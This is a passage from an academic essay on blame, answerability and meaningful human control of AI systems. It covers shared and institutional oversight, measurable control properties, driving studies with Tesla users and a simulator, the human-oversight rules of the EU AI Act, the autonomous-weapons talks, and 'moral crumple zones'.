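The student may want somebody to admit that they treated him badly, rather than an explanation. Kiener (2022), in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, asks whether we should satisfy people's desire to blame after harm from AI, or help them to overcome it. If the group leader did nothing wrong, blaming her would be unjust, so she should only have to answer for the harm, even if that disappoints him. Her answer may help him understand what happened, which resentment alone would not.

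In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener goes further. He suggests that once we have a fair and workable practice of strict answerability, it is unclear what we would still need blame for, and he challenges believers in responsibility gaps to tell us. He does allow that blame may be appropriate when somebody's answers reveal a fault. Believers in desert can reply that blame doesn't have to be useful to be appropriate. If the group leader ignored the records for weeks, the student's resentment fits what she did. Her explanation might show that she deserves blame, but it can't replace the blame.

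Having to answer for harm carries a risk for innocent people too. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff argues that answerability creates a presumption of blame that the person can defeat with a good enough explanation. A careful group leader whose records have been lost may be unable to show that she was careful. The student could then reasonably blame her, but the blame would still be unjust if Clarke is right about desert. So strict answerability gives people who oversee agents a reason of their own to keep good records.

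Demanding an answer also places obligations on the student. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* points out that those who hold a person answerable must be ready to listen to the answer, and must consider the person's capacities both at the time of the act and at the time they ask. Answering differs from blame in this respect. The bus director who died before anyone discovered her neglect was blameworthy if she met the conditions for blame when she acted, but she can't explain herself now.

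Even a perfect explanation doesn't undo the student's missed deadline. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, though they think it is easier to settle when we know who has to answer. Gardner's argument suggests the group leader may owe the student more than an explanation. If she had a reason to supervise him this month and didn't, the next best thing is probably to see him twice next month and ask the university for an extension.

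### Several contributors

Baum and colleagues analyze responsibility only for a single overseer, so their analysis leaves out shared oversight and agents that negotiate with one another. If the student's own agent and the group leader's agent had negotiated to arrange his meetings, both people would have set an agenda, and perhaps neither agenda would explain the result.

Kiener's general account covers cases with several contributors. In one example, Carol has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each fully answerable for it, because sharing responsibility among more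 people doesn't leave less for each. A larger contribution might make someone's duty to answer stronger, or make it right to ask that person first. He makes an exception for backups that are never triggered. If Dan's settings make a car speed up, and Carol's safety system would have done so if his settings hadn't, only Dan has to answer.

By this reasoning, all five people whose small mistakes delayed the brakes in the earlier example would have to answer for the child's injury, although perhaps none of them is to blame for it. The guarantee still holds, but Kiener recognises that having so many answerable people is a problem, because nobody can call all of them to account in practice, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

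Baum and colleagues consider this a manageable question about the order in which people should answer. That is true for a group leader and one provider, but it is less reassuring for parents who receive hundreds of honest accounts of small contributions and still don't know why the car didn't stop. Kiener suggests that suitably placed people could publicly take responsibility, which would allow others to hold them answerable without singling them out unfairly. Although the company's appointed director can't take over someone else's blame, she can still be useful by agreeing to answer first and putting the separate accounts together.

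### Institutions and oversight on paper

Many organisations will run agents on behalf of all their staff, so the overseer may be an institution. Baum and colleagues exclude this case too. Kiener (2023) counts collectives among those who can be responsible for harm from AI. If a university is a moral agent, it may be able to answer for itself. But if Porter is right that organisations know only what their members know, the student needs a person who can give reasons for the agenda. He may find only an official who took no part in writing it and explains it because that is her job. She would then be fulfilling a duty of office, which strict answerability was supposed to improve on.

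Individual overseers are often less independent than the example suggests. Baum and colleagues note that an employer's data policy or a funder's rules may determine part of what the group leader can write into her agenda. She can then truthfully tell the student that somebody else made the decision, and the student has to ask them. Baum and colleagues also expect overseers without enough time or support to fail at this demanding work, even if the software is sound.

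The most serious threat is oversight that exists only on paper. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An organisation can produce agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions to satisfy such a rule without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that their framework can't prevent this. They hope it makes the pretence easier to spot, since a real agenda contains reasons that somebody can defend, and a real inspection compares those reasons with what the agent did over time.

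Suppose the group leader could have corrected the agenda but signed the monthly reviews without reading them. She is answerable and, unless she has an excuse, also to blame. Now suppose the reviews are signed by a junior administrator who has no power to change the agenda or stop the agent. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls it "nominal responsibility" when a person is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. The administrator may have to tell the student what the records contain. But if she also had no way to warn anyone who could act, she had no opportunity to take precautions, and by Kiener's own reasoning she isn't morally answerable for the harm. The student should direct his demand to whoever made her formally responsible without giving her the authority to intervene.

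## What engineers measure and regulators require

An organisation that puts a powerless administrator in charge of an AI agent can still tell an inspector that a human oversees it. To find out whether the administrator has real control, the inspector needs something to check, and the 2018 conditions are too abstract to check directly. Engineers have since broken them down into properties they can build and measure, and regulators have written human oversight into law. Some of the resulting tests concern a system's behaviour, which bears on tracking, others concern what people understand, which bears on tracing, and hardly any concern whether a particular person would deserve blame.

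### Four properties for developers

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, including engineers, designers and philosophers, asked what developers would have to build to satisfy the two conditions. They collected possible solutions, grouped them by theme and arrived at four properties.

One example is a hiring system. Applicants record video answers to set questions, and software scores them on traits such as creativity by analysing their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. The software lists the applicants who reach the employer's pass mark, but nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

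| Property | What it could mean for the hiring system | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit moral domain of operation | Developers state where employers may use the software and which values limit its use, and they keep it within those limits | Mainly tracking |
| Compatible representations | Employer, applicants and software all work with the same idea of "teamwork" | Tracking |
| Ability and authority to control | The recruiter can question a score and overrule it | Whether blaming the recruiter would be fair |
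| Explicit links to responsible humans | Records show who chose the pass mark, and that person knew they were responsible for the choice | Tracing |

The first property extends an idea from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads and weather in which a car's software can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add limits on what a system ought to do. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but should only drive nails. They concede that moral limits will stay blurred, so humans have to decide when a system may cross them, and sometimes whether to use AI at all.

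The third property comes from work by the engineer Frank Flemisch and colleagues, and we can write it as an ordering:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have the authority to do. A driver who can take the wheel at any time but has lost track of the road has authority without ability. So does a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely approves the software's recommendations.

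This property comes closest of the four to a condition for deserved blame, because people who lacked the ability or authority to prevent a harm often have an excuse. But it limits what an organisation may ask of people, and someone can have the ability and authority they need without doing anything wrong.

The fourth property has two parts. Whoever makes a morally significant decision must be aware of their responsibility when they make it (the "forward link"). Others must also be able to identify the human decisions that led to each consequence of the system's actions (the "backward link"). Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. In their version, tracing fails if a record is missing, even if everyone decided responsibly.

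On their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four still may not be. Each property is also a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of each is enough.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) proposes a method for measuring tracing in automated cars. It rates how far each person involved with the car can exert meaningful control, and combines the ratings into a score. A regulator could take a low score as a warning that nobody is in a position to control the car. Somebody could still be to blame when the score is high, since the engineer who ignored her camera tests understood the car very well.

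### What Tesla users noticed

Another approach is to study a system's users. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta. They searched the transcripts for passages about tasks such as braking and changing lanes, then classified each passage by whether the car had done what the driver wanted and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the car.

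In all 37 passages in which drivers felt unsafe, the car failed to follow their reasons. It also failed to do so in 13 of the 54 passages in which they felt safe. Some drivers felt safe even when the car braked too suddenly or too late, because they could quickly take over. One nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator to be ready to do so.

These drivers felt safe because of what they themselves could do, so their sense of safety is poor evidence that the car was tracking anything. The study also measured tracking against the driver's own wishes. By that measure, a car that broke the speed limit for an impatient driver would track his reasons well, although it would not track the normative reasons against speeding.

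### A motorcyclist in the car's path

Suryana and Ashwin George also led a simulator experiment, which measured drivers' behaviour as well as their feelings. They published it in May 2026 as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. The participants were 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36, all from Delft's student and research community. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back.

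Each drive covered about 1.4 kilometres of a two-lane rural road and took less than two minutes. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, and get back before they met oncoming traffic. After some practice, each participant drove once without automation and eight times with it, four times in each of two modes:

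- **Haptic shared control.** The driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time. The driver feels the automation's force and can correct it continuously.
- **Traded control.** The driver takes over completely by turning the wheel with more than a small force. The automation gradually returns once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

At some point in every automated drive, the automation steered the car towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed him. The car would hit him unless the driver intervened. Participants had been instructed that the system might make such mistakes and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

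After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10: they had sufficient control, the car understood their intentions, they understood the car, they and the car were working together, they felt responsible, they felt safe, and they trusted the car. At the end, they described their experiences in their own words.

George and colleagues predicted eight differences in behaviour between the two modes and found four of them. The numbers in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher in traded control.

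| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Traded minus shared | *p* | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Maximum steering force | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | −0.35 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | −1.37 | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Driver and automation pushing against each other | Less | −0.10 | 0.42 | No |
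| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | 0.00 | 0.99 | No |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Lower | −0.10 | 0.36 | No |
| Deviation from the automation's path | Larger | −0.10 | 0.48 | No |

Shared control therefore seems to have kept drivers more engaged. But the two largest differences should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had to define a reaction and a takeover differently in each mode. In shared control, for instance, they counted a takeover whenever the driver began to push against the automation, which happens easily when both are turning the wheel.

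They also made 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings, and confirmed only one, that the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). Another relationship was significant but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Drivers who reacted more slowly reported *more* control (slope 0.24, *p* = 0.01). The two measures expected to predict a sense of responsibility, the number of takeovers (*p* = 0.90) and deviation from the automation's path (*p* = 0.77), did not do so.

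In an exploratory analysis, drivers gave shared control higher ratings than traded control for safety, trust, control, understanding the car and working together. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not clearly differ. One participant wrote that they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a move in shared control, and another did when physically disengaged in traded control. The study had 24 similar participants and used deliberately simple automation, and George and colleagues present the results as a trial of their method rather than as general findings about drivers.

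The result about feeling understood is a problem for measuring tracking with a questionnaire. Drivers felt understood when the wheel pushed back gently, even though the automation followed a pre-recorded path, did not adapt to them, and understood nothing about their intentions. A car that responded to no relevant reasons could therefore get a good rating if its makers tuned the steering well. The car and driver *together* could respond to the motorcyclist, but only because the driver could steer away from him.

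The question about responsibility is relevant to tracing because it concerns the driver's awareness. As the researchers point out, it measures only the forward link. It does not show whether anyone could later trace an accident to the decisions behind it.

### What a sense of control shows about blame

Suppose the same failure happens on a real road, and Anna's and Ben's cars each hit a motorcyclist. Anna reacted late but says afterwards that she felt in full control, while Ben reacted early but says he felt little control. The slope for reaction time suggests that this pattern is plausible.

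Shared control produced both higher ratings of control and faster reactions, which fits badly with one possible explanation, that a sense of control makes drivers complacent. George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who react late feel more in control because they have to make larger corrections.

Whether Anna or Ben deserves blame depends on what they could do, what they knew or should have known, and whether they took enough care. Their feelings are mainly evidence of what they believed, which can count for or against them. If Anna felt in control because the manufacturer had made a weak system feel reassuring, her mistake may excuse her. Ben's low rating counts against him if he had felt for several kilometres that he couldn't correct the car and left the automation on anyway.

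A feeling of responsibility is even weaker evidence. Participants felt responsible after the researchers simply told them it was their job to intervene. George and colleagues note that they felt this way even though the system's limits may have kept them from doing the job properly. Williams's lorry driver would probably feel responsible too, though he was not at fault.

Reaction-time data could be more useful to a court. Suppose attentive drivers need 1.5 seconds to correct a certain failure, and Anna had one second. She has a good excuse for hitting the motorcyclist, however she rated her control. If she had four seconds and was watching a film, she probably has no good excuse. Even then, investigators would have to ask whether the designers should have expected drivers to stop paying attention.

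### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law gives people who oversee AI certain powers, whether or not they feel in control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (those who develop a system or put it on the market) to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

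The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
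- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

An additional rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum.

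Most of these requirements concern tracing. The first ability on the list is close to the first clause of the 2018 tracing condition, but it belongs to the people who oversee the system, whereas a distant designer could satisfy the 2018 clause. Article 14 has no counterpart to the second clause, which is about understanding that others may have legitimate moral reactions. It also sets no standard for how well the system itself must respond to reasons, though other parts of the Act cover accuracy and training data. A recruiter who can override the software can supply a response that it lacks, provided she notices that one is needed.

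The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the administrator who could neither change nor stop the agent had been overseeing a high-risk system, her employer would have broken the oversight requirement.

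Article 14 doesn't settle who is at fault when something goes wrong. It doesn't distinguish between a recruiter who misses an unfair rejection through carelessness, one who was misled by the provider's instructions, and one who missed something nobody could have spotted. It also doesn't absolve companies that comply, or assign those that don't the blame for every later harm. A provider that makes a system impossible to override has broken a legal duty. That breach may supply the wrong that was missing from the case for blaming the provider, though the other conditions for blame must also hold.

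None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 would have applied to recruitment software from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed it to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030.

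### The talks in Geneva

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems, although the demand for meaningful human control began with autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties must agree unanimously. More than 100 states wanted new law on them when the parties met in Geneva in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) says the parties failed to agree on a treaty mandate because Russia and the United States opposed it.

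In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". Three days later, the conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. At the end of 2026, the convention still contains no binding rule that requires such control, so there is no legal standard for testing a weapon's tracking or tracing.

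One of the guiding principles the parties had endorsed in 2019 is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. This makes sense as a principle about obligations, since states can make sure that commanders always have a duty to check a weapon before they launch it, but less sense as a principle about blame, which no state can guarantee in advance.

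In a proposal that Calvert also describes, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini give the human who controls a weapon three roles: fail-safe, moral agent and "accountability attractor". Someone who can't perform the first two roles could still be held accountable under the third.

### The operator who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which looks at accidents in automated systems and how people explained them afterwards. One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open but the control panel light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

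The operators made mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts focused on those mistakes and paid too little attention to the design of the systems and the way people had to work with them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral* crumple zone, the nearest human, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

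A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. But the experiment in which readers mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car suggests that it also happens outside nuclear plants and airliners.

A rule that requires a human overseer can make the problem worse. Suppose a company requires a recruiter to approve all 600 rejections its hiring software makes each day. In an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each, although the interviews last ten minutes. Months later, it emerges that the software has been marking down applicants with a regional accent. The company's records show that she approved every rejection, so rejected applicants and journalists will probably blame her, and the company can then replace her and keep the software. She may even blame herself, much as the drivers in the simulator felt responsible because someone had told them they were.

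Defenders of meaningful human control can reply, with good reason, that tracing forbids this when properly applied. The 2018 condition refers to understanding the system and to *legitimate* moral reactions. The recruiter could not have understood how the software treated accents, and blaming her for missing the pattern would not be legitimate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state that people should not be in a system merely as scapegoats and must be able to act on their responsibility.

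This reply shows that the recruiter doesn't meet the tracing condition. It doesn't quite show that the condition forbids the arrangement, because the condition requires only one qualified person, and that could be the software's chief engineer while the recruiter took the blame. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility protects her better, if it applies to everyone in the system. Her responsibility for 600 decisions a day exceeds her ability to make them, so the company has to give her fewer decisions, give her more help, or move the responsibility to someone else.

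A company could still satisfy the ordering by making nobody responsible for anything, which would be fair to the recruiter but leave the applicants unprotected. We therefore also need the forward-looking part of the requirement, which gives somebody the duty to find out whether the software treats applicants fairly. The manager who set the target of 600 is an obvious candidate, since he has the authority to lower it and could order a test of the software.

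No design requirement can stop people from blaming the recruiter anyway. But if the company keeps records of how long she had for each decision, what she could see on her screen and who set the target, she has a chance of defending herself.
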